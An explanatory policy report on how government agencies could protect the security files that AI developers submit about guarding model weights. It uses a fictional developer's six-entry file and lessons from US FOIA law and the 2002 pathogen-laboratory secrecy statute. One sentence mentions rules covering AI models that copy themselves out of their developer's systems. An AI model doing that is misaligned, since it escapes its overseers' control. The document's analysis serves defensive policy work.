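# Protecting the security information AI developers disclose to government reviewers

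## What developers tell reviewers about their security, and how it can reach attackers

Governments that oversee advanced AI have begun to ask the companies that build it how well they guard their systems against theft. To answer, a company has to describe its defences and known weaknesses. The documents that do this are its security file, and the government body that receives and judges them is the reviewing agency. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have given US agencies similar documents for more than twenty years. In both fields, most of the details a reviewer needs would also be useful to a thief.

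Someone stealing an AI model mainly wants its weights, the numbers it learned during training, because whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a US research institute, gave the reported cost of training GPT-4, then among the strongest models, as $78 million, and the cost of running a model as less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief pays only the running cost and avoids the developer's monitoring and limits on use.

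It is uncertain how often model weights have been stolen or leaked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. The two statements are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft. Some thefts may also be unknown, because a successful thief has little reason to disclose them.

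### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer who must judge whether model weights are safe needs to know where the copies are stored, who can access them, which controls protect them, how those controls performed in testing, and which flaws found in testing remain unfixed.

Customers use the model online at all hours, so the company has to keep copies of the weights loaded on machines with some path to the internet. RAND notes that this limits how far the company can isolate the weights. People with access to the weights are also a risk, though an easier one to reduce. Few uses of the weights require anyone to read them in full, so a developer can put a narrow interface in front of them that answers queries without handing over the file. The reviewer then wants to know who can bypass that interface.

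There are published lists of security controls for AI developers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the measures the European Union expects under its Code of Practice, which spells out the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These measures are access controls, encryption, hardened interfaces, protection against insiders, independent testing and simulated attacks. The Code also covers models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

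A reviewer learns little from general promises about security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge of "strong access controls and strong authentication mechanisms" around its training systems, code and weights. The graders gave the developer zero for measurable security thresholds because the pledge contained no numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and can miss a gap between its documents and its practice. At the next level, they rely mainly on direct evidence collected over months and can catch basic failures of security controls.

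How much security a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels. A draft standard for the highest, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes it as security that could plausibly stop "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly promised to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

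Developers have a fair reason to withhold some security information. RAND accepts that developers know things they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far outside the company. Brundage and colleagues list "detailed security documentation" alongside model weights as a sensitive asset.

### A fictional security file

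Larkfield is an invented frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Suppose that in January it gives a reviewing agency a file with six entries:

1. Larkfield encrypts its model weights in storage and in transit.
2. Working copies of the weights sit in three data centres: one that Larkfield owns, in Ohio, and two that it rents, in Oregon and Finland.
3. Forty-one employees can read the weights in full. Most of them belong to the team that tunes the model for speed.
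4. An alarm goes off when more than 50 gigabytes leave the weight servers within an hour.
5. In November, testers whom Larkfield had hired got from a contractor's laptop to a weight server in nine days, by way of the backup service.
6. The flaw in the backup service is still open. The fix for this flaw is due in March.

Larkfield could safely publish entry 1, but entry 4 would help a thief by revealing the alarm threshold. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief who knows the threshold can copy them at 49 gigabytes an hour and finish in about 41 hours without setting off the alarm. Without entry 4, the thief would have to guess the threshold, and guessing too high would alert the security team. Entries 5 and 6 together reveal a way in and the date by which an attacker would have to use it.

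The file is also very small. RAND argues that the size of model weights makes their theft easier to notice, whereas an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorized because it is far shorter. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same reasoning to research know-how, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Three sentences about a backup service can leak in the same ways, and a system that watches for large transfers will not detect the leak.

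### The Freedom of Information Act

A file that reaches a US federal agency generally becomes an agency record, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to it. Any person has a right of access to such records, "enforceable in court", in the words of CSOSA's *FOIA*, a guide from the federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. The right has nine numbered exceptions, or exemptions. Five matter most for a security file, and an archived federal guide, *FOIA Exemptions*, lists them in roughly these terms:

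- Exemption 1 covers classified information on national defence and foreign relations.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another federal law bars from release.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and other confidential business information.
- Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies that a legal privilege protects.
- Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records whose release would do one of several listed harms, such as interfering with a case.

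A law that triggers Exemption 3 is called a withholding statute. According to *Nine Exemptions*, a page from the federal alcohol and tobacco tax bureau (TTB), a confidentiality clause qualifies only if it leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of matter to withhold.

Unlike Exemption 3, the other FOIA exemptions let an agency withhold information but do not require it to, as the Digital Media Law Project's *FOIA Exemptions* explains. The Department of Commerce's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions* accordingly reserves the option to release exempt material where the department foresees no harm and no other law forbids it. A company harmed by such a release cannot sue under FOIA and can only use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions, according to Quimbee's *The Nine FOIA Exemptions*,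 a lesson for law students. A developer therefore has good reason to want a statute that requires withholding, especially because court rulings decide how far Exemption 4, and Exemption 2 on internal personnel rules, reach.

When an agency can separate the protected passages of a record from the rest, it redacts them and releases what remains. The federal truck-safety regulator, FMCSA, describes this practice for its own records in *FOIA Exemptions*. Someone who requested the Larkfield file, for example, might receive entry 1 with the other five entries blacked out.

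### Five routes out of an agency

Anyone may file a **records request**, including a person acting for someone else. A statute that requires officials to withhold the information closes this route, except when someone makes a clerical error, because they no longer decide case by case whether a release would do harm.

A lawsuit can expose some of a developer's security information even when a statute lets the agency withhold it. Someone whose records request is refused can sue, and the agency must then justify the refusal to a judge. It usually does so with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The statute narrows the dispute to whether it covers the record, but the case still goes ahead, and the index can reveal something. An entry such as "test report, backup service, 14 pages" would point a thief to the backup service. The developer and the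 government may also sue each other, in which case the file can become evidence and a judge decides what stays sealed.

An attacker could break into the agency's network and copy a developer's file. Intruders into US agencies have had the chance to do this more than once since 2015. An agency that reviews several developers is a more valuable target than any one of them, because a single intrusion could expose every file. A ban on disclosure does not prevent this kind of theft, but legislators can require and fund more secure storage.

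**An insider**, either an agency employee or a contractor, could pass the file on for money, under pressure or out of conviction. Criminal penalties will deter some people but cannot physically stop anyone, and limits on printing and downloading do little when the useful part is short enough to memorize. The only reliable way to reduce this risk is to let fewer people read the file.

**Onward sharing** occurs when the agency sends the file to another department, a contractor, a legislative committee or a foreign partner. A secrecy law can limit who the agency sends it to and bind some recipients. Recipients the law doesn't cover follow their own rules, and each new copy can reach attackers through any of the other four routes. The exposure also grows the longer the agency or any recipient keeps the file after the review ends.

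### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

Security specialists have argued for well over a century about how much protection secrecy provides. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as saying that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and under the third principle users must be able to change it easily. Petitcolas generalises from these two principles that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

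*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make good secrets. People can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from losing one, and they can calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key. A secret design has neither advantage. But sometimes there is no key to rely on, as with a troopship, whose safety depends on hiding its route.

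A company network lies somewhere between the cipher and the ship. In a newsletter essay, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2002) argued that the exact settings of a firewall need more protection than the placement of the devices, and the placement more than the brand. He also pointed out that Kerckhoffs's principle is advice on how to build a system, and that whether to publish the design is a separate decision, though people often confuse the two. He thought publication helps when outsiders are able and willing to check the design and when others on the same side can learn from it. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argued more strongly for openness. They called it "extremely dangerous" to discourage discussion of weaknesses, since open analysis exposes flaws the designers missed.

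Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried in 2004 to work out when openness improves security and when secrecy does. As summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by showing them something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. He favours openness when disclosure helps mainly defenders, as with open-source software, and military-style secrecy when it helps mainly attackers. When it would help both a great deal, he suggests sharing the information with chosen defenders. When it would help neither much, it may as well be public.

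Hiding how a defence works is less useful when attackers can test it repeatedly. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which works on the first trespasser, but the next ones hear about it and walk round. Firewalls and mass-market programs face thousands of attempts that take little effort, by people who share what they learn, so hiding their workings achieves little. The same is true of Larkfield's outward-facing systems. It is less true of its internal network, where an intruder who trips an alarm may lose access before learning much, so hidden details stay useful for longer.

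Swire did not trust agencies to strike the balance themselves. The 2001 draft argues that government bodies, which face no market competition, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. It also criticises a bill of the time that would have created a new FOIA exemption for computer security information, arguing that it would give suppliers of weak security too little reason to improve. In a 2006 follow-up, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* outlines, Swire treats competitive advantage as a separate reason for companies to keep secrets. That matters for Larkfield, whose test result in entry 5 is embarrassing as well as dangerous.

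### The two tests and the Larkfield file

Kerckhoffs's concern with replaceable secrets and Swire's two questions give the following rough judgments.

| Entry | Help to a thief | Help to defenders | Swire's case | Time Larkfield needs to change the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption | Almost none | Almost none | Public domain | No need |
| 2. Sites | Some | Little | Military, weakly | Years |
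| 3. Forty-one readers | Some | Some | Information sharing, weakly | Weeks |
| 4. Alarm threshold | Much | Little | Military | Minutes |
| 5. Test result | Much | Much | Information sharing | Until the repair |
| 6. Open flaw | Much, until March | Little | Military | Until March |

Entry 3 shows why it makes sense to judge the parts of an entry separately. Outsiders can use the number 41 to ask whether so many people need full access, and a thief gains little from it. But a thief could use the team's name to work out whom to bribe or deceive. An agency could publish the number and redact the name.

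The alarm threshold is the item in the file most like a key, because Larkfield can change it as soon as it learns of a leak. But if nobody notices the break-in at the agency, the old threshold stays in use. A control that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would be stronger. If Larkfield capped all traffic out of the weight servers at one gigabyte an hour, copying two terabytes would take twelve weeks, even for a thief who knew about the cap.

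The defenders' interests diverge on entry 5, the flaw in the backup service. Other companies may run the same service, and its maker needs to know of the flaw, so keeping it secret leaves them all exposed. But telling them means sharing the information further, which carries its own risks.

Kerckhoffs's principle is least reassuring for Entry 6, because a system with a known, unrepaired flaw depends on secrecy, whatever its designers intended. Until March, the only protection is that few people know about the flaw. That is tolerable for two months, but other weaknesses last much longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some security improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. An agency that holds a candid account of those weaknesses has to protect it from theft for as long as they remain.

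## The 2002 US law that keeps pathogen laboratories' security records secret

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to several addresses in the United States, including congressional offices in Washington. The attacks showed how poorly prepared the government was for biological terrorism. Members of Congress soon introduced a bill, which became law about six months later, according to *Responding to Bioterrorism*, a law journal analysis. The president signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act on June 12, 2002. It gave the government control over select agents, which are officially listed pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health.

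### What laboratories submit

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program together. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), handles threats to people. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles threats to animals and plants. The FBI runs background checks on people who will have access to the regulated pathogens and toxins.

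A laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent. CDC's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020), a public notice about the select agent program's database, lists what the laboratory hands over. The application form gives the building and room, the pathogens, and the name, birth date and job title of everyone who needs access to them. The laboratory must also supply its security, biosafety and incident response plans. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, and the file includes the laboratory's written answers to their questions. The laboratory later submits requests to transfer pathogens and reports of any theft, loss or release.

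The file also stays current, because the program's final rules required a laboratory to apply for an amendment before changing anything in its registration (APHIS, 2005). Current information would be as useful to a thief who obtained the file as to an inspector.

### The five protected categories

The secrecy rule is subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. 262a). It bars certain federal agencies from disclosing five kinds of information under FOIA. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed that the 2002 act triggers FOIA's Exemption 3, according to Justia's summary of *Civil Beat Law Center v. Centers for Disease Control & Prevention* (2019).

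The ban applies only to disclosure under FOIA, so it does not prohibit an official from describing a laboratory's locks at a conference or giving its file to a reporter. Other laws may punish those disclosures, but subsection (h) carries no penalty. The fines elsewhere in the section, up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, are for breaking the rules on handling pathogens.

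Item A requires the agency to withhold any registration or transfer document that a laboratory submitted, whether or not its release would do harm. It does not mention security plans, but a laboratory must submit one to register, so the plan probably counts as a registration document. Item A also covers information that officials derive from these documents, but only to the extent that it shows which pathogen a particular laboratory holds, or the laboratory's identity or location. It would not cover a count of laboratories that work with anthrax.

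**The national database (item B).** The act orders the Secretary of Health and Human Services to maintain a database of registered laboratories, their locations and their pathogens. Agencies must automatically withhold the entire database. They must also withhold any other compilation of registration or transfer information, to the extent that it reveals details of particular sites.

**Security measures (item C).** Agencies must withhold any part of a record that discloses the "site-specific or transfer-specific safeguard and security measures" a laboratory uses to prevent unauthorized access. They do not have to find that disclosure would be dangerous. Item C applies no matter who wrote the record, so it covers an email between two officials as well as the laboratory's own plan, but the agency can withhold only the relevant passages. A description of an air filter that keeps a virus from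 escaping seems to fall outside item C, because the filter does not prevent unauthorized access. A description of a broken lock is a harder case, because the lock is a failed measure and the text mentions only measures in use.

**Item D covers notices of theft, loss or release.** Agencies must withhold these notices in full and automatically, however old or minor the incident. Unlike items C and E, item D does not limit the secrecy to certain passages, so an agency cannot release a notice with the laboratory's name blacked out. The public may still learn of a dangerous release, because the Secretary must alert the health authorities and, where necessary, the public after finding that a release threatens public health or safety. For a theft, the laboratory must tell the Secretary and the police, but the section does not require anyone to tell the public.

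**Inspection reports (item E).** This is the only item that requires a finding of danger before information can be withheld. An agency may black out the passages that identify the laboratory, its location or its pathogen if it determines that disclosure "would endanger public health or safety". Without that finding, it must release them unless another exemption applies. Security measures in the same report remain secret under item C.

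The finding must rest on the facts of the case. The Ninth Circuit held that the CDC had not justified withholding information about a University of Hawaii laboratory whose location was already on the internet. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the CDC's position bordered on "the categorical exemption Congress considered and rejected", as quoted in Civil Beat's *Court Rejects Feds Withholding Of Info In UH Biolab Inspection Report* (2019).

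Congress backdated subsection (h) to April 1996, when an earlier antiterrorism law took effect, so the ban also covers papers that laboratories filed under that law's rules. The ban has no end date, and an agency must keep withholding a registration paper for as long as it holds the paper, even if the laboratory has closed.

### Which agencies the ban binds

Subsection (h) binds the departments of Health and Human Services, Justice, Agriculture and Transportation. It also binds any federal agency that is registered or has a registered component, and any agency that funds work on select agents and receives protected information from a registered laboratory.

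The ban also applies to a federal agency that gets a record from one of the four named departments, but the text guarantees this for only one transfer. Suppose the CDC sends a laboratory's papers to the State Department, which forwards them to the Treasury. The State Department must refuse a FOIA request for them because it got them from part of HHS. The Treasury got them from a department that is not among the four, so the ban applies to the Treasury only if it qualifies in some other way. The Treasury could still use FOIA's other exemptions, which subsection (h) leaves intact, but most of those are optional.

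Ordinary FOIA rules still apply to some information, such as the program's general security requirements and statistics on registrations, refusals and inspections. An agency that wanted to keep these secret would need another exemption.

Subsection (h) does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress or any of its committees or subcommittees. Under another part of the section, the Secretary sends two committees a yearly summary of theft, loss and release notices. Since a 2022 amendment, the Secretary must also tell those committees within 72 hours of learning of a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory, and update them within another 14 days. Subsection (h) does not restrict what a committee does with a record it receives, because its disclosure ban applies only to federal agencies.

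An agency also cannot use subsection (h) to withhold information that another federal law or a treaty requires it to disclose. The section protects information in only one kind of lawsuit, a challenge by a person or laboratory that the program has turned down. In those cases, no one can force the government to make protected information public, and the judge may read sensitive documents without showing them to the other side.

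### The agricultural version

The same act created a nearly identical provision for threats to animals and plants, in subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins* (7 U.S.C. 8401). This provision also protects permits issued before June 12, 2002, and its rule on derived information covers any "specific person", registered or not. To withhold information from inspection reports, the agency must find that disclosing it would endanger animal or plant health or products.

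Some pathogens are on both lists. APHIS and the CDC arranged for each laboratory to deal with only one agency on most matters, so the test for releasing an inspection report may depend on which agency inspected the laboratory. An archived page from the program's website, National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act*, reprinted only the agricultural version as the program's disclosure policy, without the test for CDC inspections, which is danger to people.

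### State universities

People who want information about a pathogen laboratory can often request it from the university that runs it. If that is a state university, the state's public records law governs the request instead of FOIA. A ban on disclosure under FOIA therefore does not apply, even if a federal agency would have to withhold an identical record.

Texas Tech University signed an agreement with a US Army command to keep a study of toxin mixtures confidential. When someone requested the proposal and safety papers, the university and the Army cited exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Texas Attorney General's *OR2005-04168* (2005) rejected that argument because FOIA applies only to federal agencies. It also held that a state body cannot promise confidentiality unless a statute allows it. The ruling let the university withhold some research details under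 a state law that protects commercially valuable work, but it rejected the university's claims that releasing the rest would help someone build a weapon or reveal where weapons material was.

The second case concerned the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, which kept a collection of viruses under a federal contract and sent samples to other researchers. Someone requested the agreements that went with those samples. The university argued that its staff were acting as federal agents, but the contract stated that they were not. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2009-02951A* (2009) ordered the university to withhold the locations of select agents under the Texas Homeland Security Act and to release the rest of the papers at issue. A state without such a law might have had to release the locations too.

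The CDC shares its files with state officials, and state laws on releasing them differ. Some may apply a federal exemption when a federal agency has supplied the record.

### Who can receive the registry's records

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to publish a notice about systems in which they look up records by a person's name. The CDC's notice covers the unclassified database where laboratories now file their paperwork through a web portal. Because the notice concerns records that staff retrieve by name or by a Justice Department identification number, it may not cover every file on an institution. But it lists security plans among the database's contents, and it is the fullest public account of how the program handles them.

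The notice lists twelve "routine uses", which are disclosures outside HHS that do not need the consent of the person concerned. An older version, HHS's *SORN 09-20-0170*, listed six. The recipients now include:

- the Agriculture Department, and contractors who help run the program;
- state health and agriculture departments, in emergencies or disease outbreaks;
- the Justice Department and courts, in proceedings that involve the government;
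- any federal, state, tribal, local or foreign authority responsible for a law that a record suggests someone has broken;
- agencies, "entities, and persons" whose help HHS needs after a data breach.

Subsection (h) would bind the federal agencies on this list, but not a state health department, a foreign prosecutor or a private firm responding to a breach. The notice requires contractors to maintain Privacy Act safeguards but sets no such condition for the other recipients. People named in the records can ask for a list of the disclosures made about them, but the notice gives laboratories no similar way to find out who has received their security plans.

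### How the CDC guards the records and how long it keeps them

Only staff and contractors who work on oversight have routine access to the records, and they need either a Secret-level clearance or one for high-risk positions of public trust. The system logs unauthorized access attempts, which program staff review regularly. Paper files stay in locked cabinets behind electronic card readers. The 2020 notice also lists encryption, firewalls and intrusion detection, which the older version did not mention. It describes logging in with a user name and password but no second step, such as a code from a separate device, although the federal security standards it cites may require one.

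The CDC keeps the records for ten years, or until it no longer needs them for litigation or other records purposes. The notice does not specify when the ten years begin. Inactive files go to a federal records center, which needs HHS approval before destroying anything. Staff then shred the paper and wipe or demagnetize the disks.

A security plan held for ten years may still be useful to a thief. Parts of it soon lose their value as guards change their schedules and laboratories replace their alarms, but a storeroom or loading dock may stay in the same place. The CDC also makes daily backups and stores them at another site, which gives a thief a second place to look.

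### The Larkfield file under subsection (h)

Suppose Congress copied subsection (h) into a law on AI developers, replacing pathogens with model weights, and Larkfield submitted its six-entry security file as part of its required registration. Item A would then require the agency to withhold the whole file, including facts the agency could safely publish, such as the encryption in entry 1 and the number of employees in entry 3.

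If the agency's inspectors instead visited Larkfield and wrote the same six facts into their own report, the agency would have to go through that report passage by passage.

| Entry | Likely treatment in an inspection report | Finding of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption | Probably secret as a security measure (item C) | No |
| 2. Sites | Secret only if release would be dangerous (item E) | Yes |
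| 3. Forty-one readers | Unclear, since a number of people may not count as a measure | No, if item C applies |
| 4. Alarm threshold | Secret as a security measure (item C) | No |
| 5. Test result | Partly secret, where it describes the defences the testers met (item C) | No, for that part |
| 6. Open flaw | Unclear, since a flaw may not count as a measure | No, if item C applies |

Entry 6 is the most dangerous in the file until March, but item C protects it less clearly than it protects entry 1. The agency could argue that describing the flaw also reveals how the backup service connects to the weight servers, and therefore reveals part of Larkfield's defences. Someone requesting the report could reply that a flaw does not prevent anything. Item E would not resolve this disagreement, because it covers only a laboratory's holdings, identity and location. The agency might then have to rely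 on Exemption 4, which is optional.

Item E hides the laboratory's name but lets the public read about its failings. This is reasonable when there are many laboratories, because a report of a faulty lock is of little use to someone who cannot tell whose lock it is. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and a reader who knew that Larkfield rents space in Oregon and Finland could recognise it in a report with its name blacked out. A version of the law for AI developers would therefore need to protect unrepaired flaws and test results directly.

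It would also need an end date for some of that protection. Larkfield plans to repair the backup service in March, but under item A as Congress wrote it, the agency would still have to refuse requests for the January file years later. By then the test result could no longer help a thief, but the public might still learn from it how well the company had guarded its model.

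## What pathogen laboratory secrecy concealed and how disclosure widened, 2006 to 2025

Because the 2002 law keeps outsiders from reading a laboratory's filings, the public depends on the CDC or the Agriculture Department to catch anything wrong in them or left out of them. In 2006 the CDC missed a select agent infection at Texas A&M University. A small watchdog group found it by asking the university for its records.

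### The infection at Texas A&M

On February 9, 2006, a researcher at the university helped with an experiment in which colleagues turned *Brucella* bacteria into a fine mist inside a chamber. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, an illness that often starts like flu and can become severe. The researcher knew tuberculosis well but was neither trained nor approved to work with *Brucella*. Her protective glasses were adequate for tuberculosis but did not fit tightly, and investigators concluded the bacteria had entered through her eyes. She fell ill more than six weeks later, and a doctor mistook the illness for flu. The state health laboratory confirmed brucellosis on April 16.

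The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reconstructed these events in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007). A laboratory must report an exposure to a select agent immediately, but Texas A&M waited a year. In November 2006 GAO investigators met the university's key officials, including everyone who knew about the case, and asked whether any worker had been exposed. Nobody mentioned the case. In August 2007 the university's biosafety officer gave GAO an investigation report that was dated June 17, 2006, but discussed incidents from 2007. The university never explained the discrepancy.

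GAO gives two dates for the CDC's routine inspection, February 22, 2006, and April 2006. Nobody could have known of the infection on February 22, thirteen days after the exposure. The diagnosis came in April. GAO faults the inspectors for missing the illness, which is unfair if the February date is right. But it also faults them for missing unauthorized experiments, unapproved people in the laboratories, and the disappearance of vials and infected animals.

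The Sunshine Project, a group based in Texas, found the infection. Its requests for information went back to October 2006, according to its press release *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*. It used the state's public records law, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* confirms, and in April 2007 it received the documents that revealed the infection. The university reported the case to the CDC that month. According to GAO, the claim that the group's pressure forced the report comes from the group itself, but the timing makes it believable.

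A FOIA request to the CDC would have failed even without the 2002 law, because the CDC had no notice of the infection to disclose. If the laboratory had been private, the group would have had no records law to use.

The CDC did better at its next inspection, once it had a reason to look, and found clinical records showing that several workers had raised levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university reported those cases on April 24, 2007. When the Sunshine Project obtained documents about them in June, it announced that the university had covered up the infections "until now", although the CDC had known for two months. The university doubted that the exposures had happened on its premises, since one worker had come from a clinical laboratory in China and another said the exposure dated back many years, but CDC officials disagreed.

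On June 30, 2007, the CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all work with select agents. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad order, according to *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The Sunshine Project obtained and published the order. The CDC would not list the pathogens the order covered, citing security.

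Texas A&M later agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for select agent violations. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that, according to a spokesman for the HHS inspector general's office, the rules allowed $500,000 per violation and the office had counted more than a dozen. The university disputed the count.

OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the inspector general's archived penalty list, identifies the payer only as "A Texas University", although the name had been in the news for months by then. The allegations covered security as well as safety. The university allegedly had no record of who had entered at least seven laboratory rooms, kept an unreliable inventory, and failed to implement proper security plans. It denied liability, as did every party that settled with the office.

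GAO concluded more broadly that oversight relied largely on laboratories policing themselves, and that if others had similar lapses, they were not reporting them and the CDC was not finding them. Keeping reports secret can make a laboratory more willing to be candid, but Texas A&M's failure to report its lapses shows that secrecy does not guarantee candour.

### Five laboratories without names

GAO turned from accidents to break-ins with *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008), which examined the outer security of the five US laboratories then operating at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, used for viruses such as Ebola. Investigators read each laboratory's risk assessment and security plan, visited the site and checked for 15 controls. Five concerned the layout: an outer boundary, a buffer zone against bombs, vehicle barriers, loading docks away from the main building, and no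 windows giving direct access to the laboratory. Five concerned detection, including lighting, cameras on every entrance, and alarms linked to the cameras. The last five were armed guards at entrances, armed patrols, X-ray and metal screening, and checks on vehicles and visitors.

GAO did not test whether the controls worked. It also did not assess computer security, the threat from insiders or anything beyond the building's entrances, so a high score meant only that the perimeter was well guarded.

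| Laboratory | Controls in place, of 15 | Main gaps | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Alarms not linked to cameras | Linked them, according to the laboratory |
| B | 15 | None | None needed |
| C | 3 | Unguarded loading dock, no live camera monitoring, few barriers | Visitor screening, a command center, cameras on all entrances |
| D | 13 | No armed guards at entrances, no vehicle screening | Vehicle inspection station under construction in 2008 |
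| E | 4 | Window into the laboratory, unarmed guards, alarms monitored off site | Vehicle barriers, buffer zone |

At laboratory C, GAO's team watched a pedestrian walk into the building through the loading dock. The CDC had approved the security plans of both laboratories with weak security. Its rules required a plan "sufficient" to prevent theft but did not specify a fence, a camera or a guard. The three strong laboratories had more protection because other federal agencies required it. Security officials at C and E told GAO that their managers had little incentive to spend more because the laboratories already met the CDC's requirements.

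HHS replied that its rules set objectives and left the methods to each laboratory, and that security differed because each laboratory planned for its own risks. It also asked which experts GAO had consulted and whether anyone had peer-reviewed the 15 controls. Those questions were fair, because GAO had drawn up the list largely from its own experience. But HHS did not comment on the specific weaknesses, such as the open loading dock.

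GAO withheld the five names at HHS's request, although its testimony a year earlier had named Texas A&M and described a power failure at the CDC's new level 4 building in Atlanta. Construction workers had cut a grounding cable without anyone noticing, and lightning then knocked out main and backup power, shutting down the system that keeps air from flowing out of the containment area. The building held no live pathogens at the time.

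GAO released its findings on October 16, 2008, according to CIDRAP's *GAO says tighter security needed at two BSL-4 labs* (2008). It had not named the two laboratories with weak security, but an Associated Press story of the same date, carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *Security lax at high-level research facilities* (2008), identified them as Georgia State University's in Atlanta and the Southwest Foundation for Biomedical Research in San Antonio. The reporters said GAO's details were enough to identify them. There were only five candidates, and GAO had published most of the clues itself. Its 2007 testimony had listed a Georgia State laboratory and a privately funded one in San Antonio among the country's few level 4 sites, and its 2008 report added the window, the loading dock and the urban setting.

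The San Antonio laboratory's president spoke openly about plans to tighten the perimeter. Georgia State said it was already improving security but did not confirm that it was one of the two.

Publication may have sped up the repairs. GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2009) found that both laboratories had made progress on their own while the CDC had taken only limited action. Laboratory C had made many improvements, and Laboratory E had made a few and set up a committee to consider others. But publicity was not the only pressure, because GAO had discussed the problems with officials at each site before publishing, and members of Congress were pressing the CDC.

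Naming the laboratories also carried a risk, because the press identified them before they had fixed their security gaps. Five months later, in March 2009, C had only partly dealt with its loading dock, and E still lacked a command center and full camera coverage. Larkfield's entry 6, the open flaw in the backup service, would pose the same problem if it became public in January. But a thief could learn more about an unguarded dock by visiting the laboratory than by reading the article, whereas a flaw inside a company network isn't visible from outside, so publishing it would tell an attacker more.

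GAO's 2009 follow-up also reported that CDC inspection officials said their training and experience had focused on safety. The CDC, which regulated the laboratories and judged their security plans, was therefore short of people trained in security.

### The CDC's own suspended laboratory

In the mid-2010s, USA TODAY tried to find out which laboratories the program had punished. The CDC and the Agriculture Department kept the names of suspended laboratories secret, citing security and the 2002 law. The CDC also repeatedly refused to answer questions about enforcement at its own laboratories, according to a copy of the newspaper's reporting posted on SOFREP, a military news site.

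The newspaper won a FOIA appeal, and the records showed that one of the suspended laboratories belonged to the CDC, which the agency then admitted for the first time. The CDC's facilities were among a small group of operators that had been sanctioned repeatedly and had the worst regulatory histories in the country.

This disclosure is the most troubling because the CDC had a stake in the secrecy. It ran laboratories, helped run the program that inspected them, and helped decide which enforcement records the public could see. The Agriculture Department had the same conflict of interest. An agency that reviewed AI developers' security while running powerful models of its own would face a similar one.

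Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, told the newspaper, "There is no security rationale for withholding the identities of the suspended labs." His argument is strong for the CDC laboratory, which had lost its permit over safety violations and whose existence was no secret. It is weaker for laboratories suspended over security failures, because they may still have pathogens in their freezers and a thief who learned their names would know where security was poor.

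Other requesters got partial results. The CDC lost on the question of public danger in the lawsuit over the University of Hawaii's laboratory, but the appeals court let it withhold the names and contact details of its staff involved in the inspection. According to Justia, the court relied on FOIA's Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy.

The advocacy group Judicial Watch asked the program for records in January 2022 and received 25 redacted pages. They described animal escapes, defective protective equipment and failures of containment, according to the group's announcement, *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*. The redactions let the program release accounts of escaped animals at unnamed sites without disclosing security breaches at named ones.

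The yearly summaries that go to Congress are now public too. The Black Vault, an online document archive, has posted 39 pages of them for 2002 to 2015 under the title *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents*.

### Publishing totals without names

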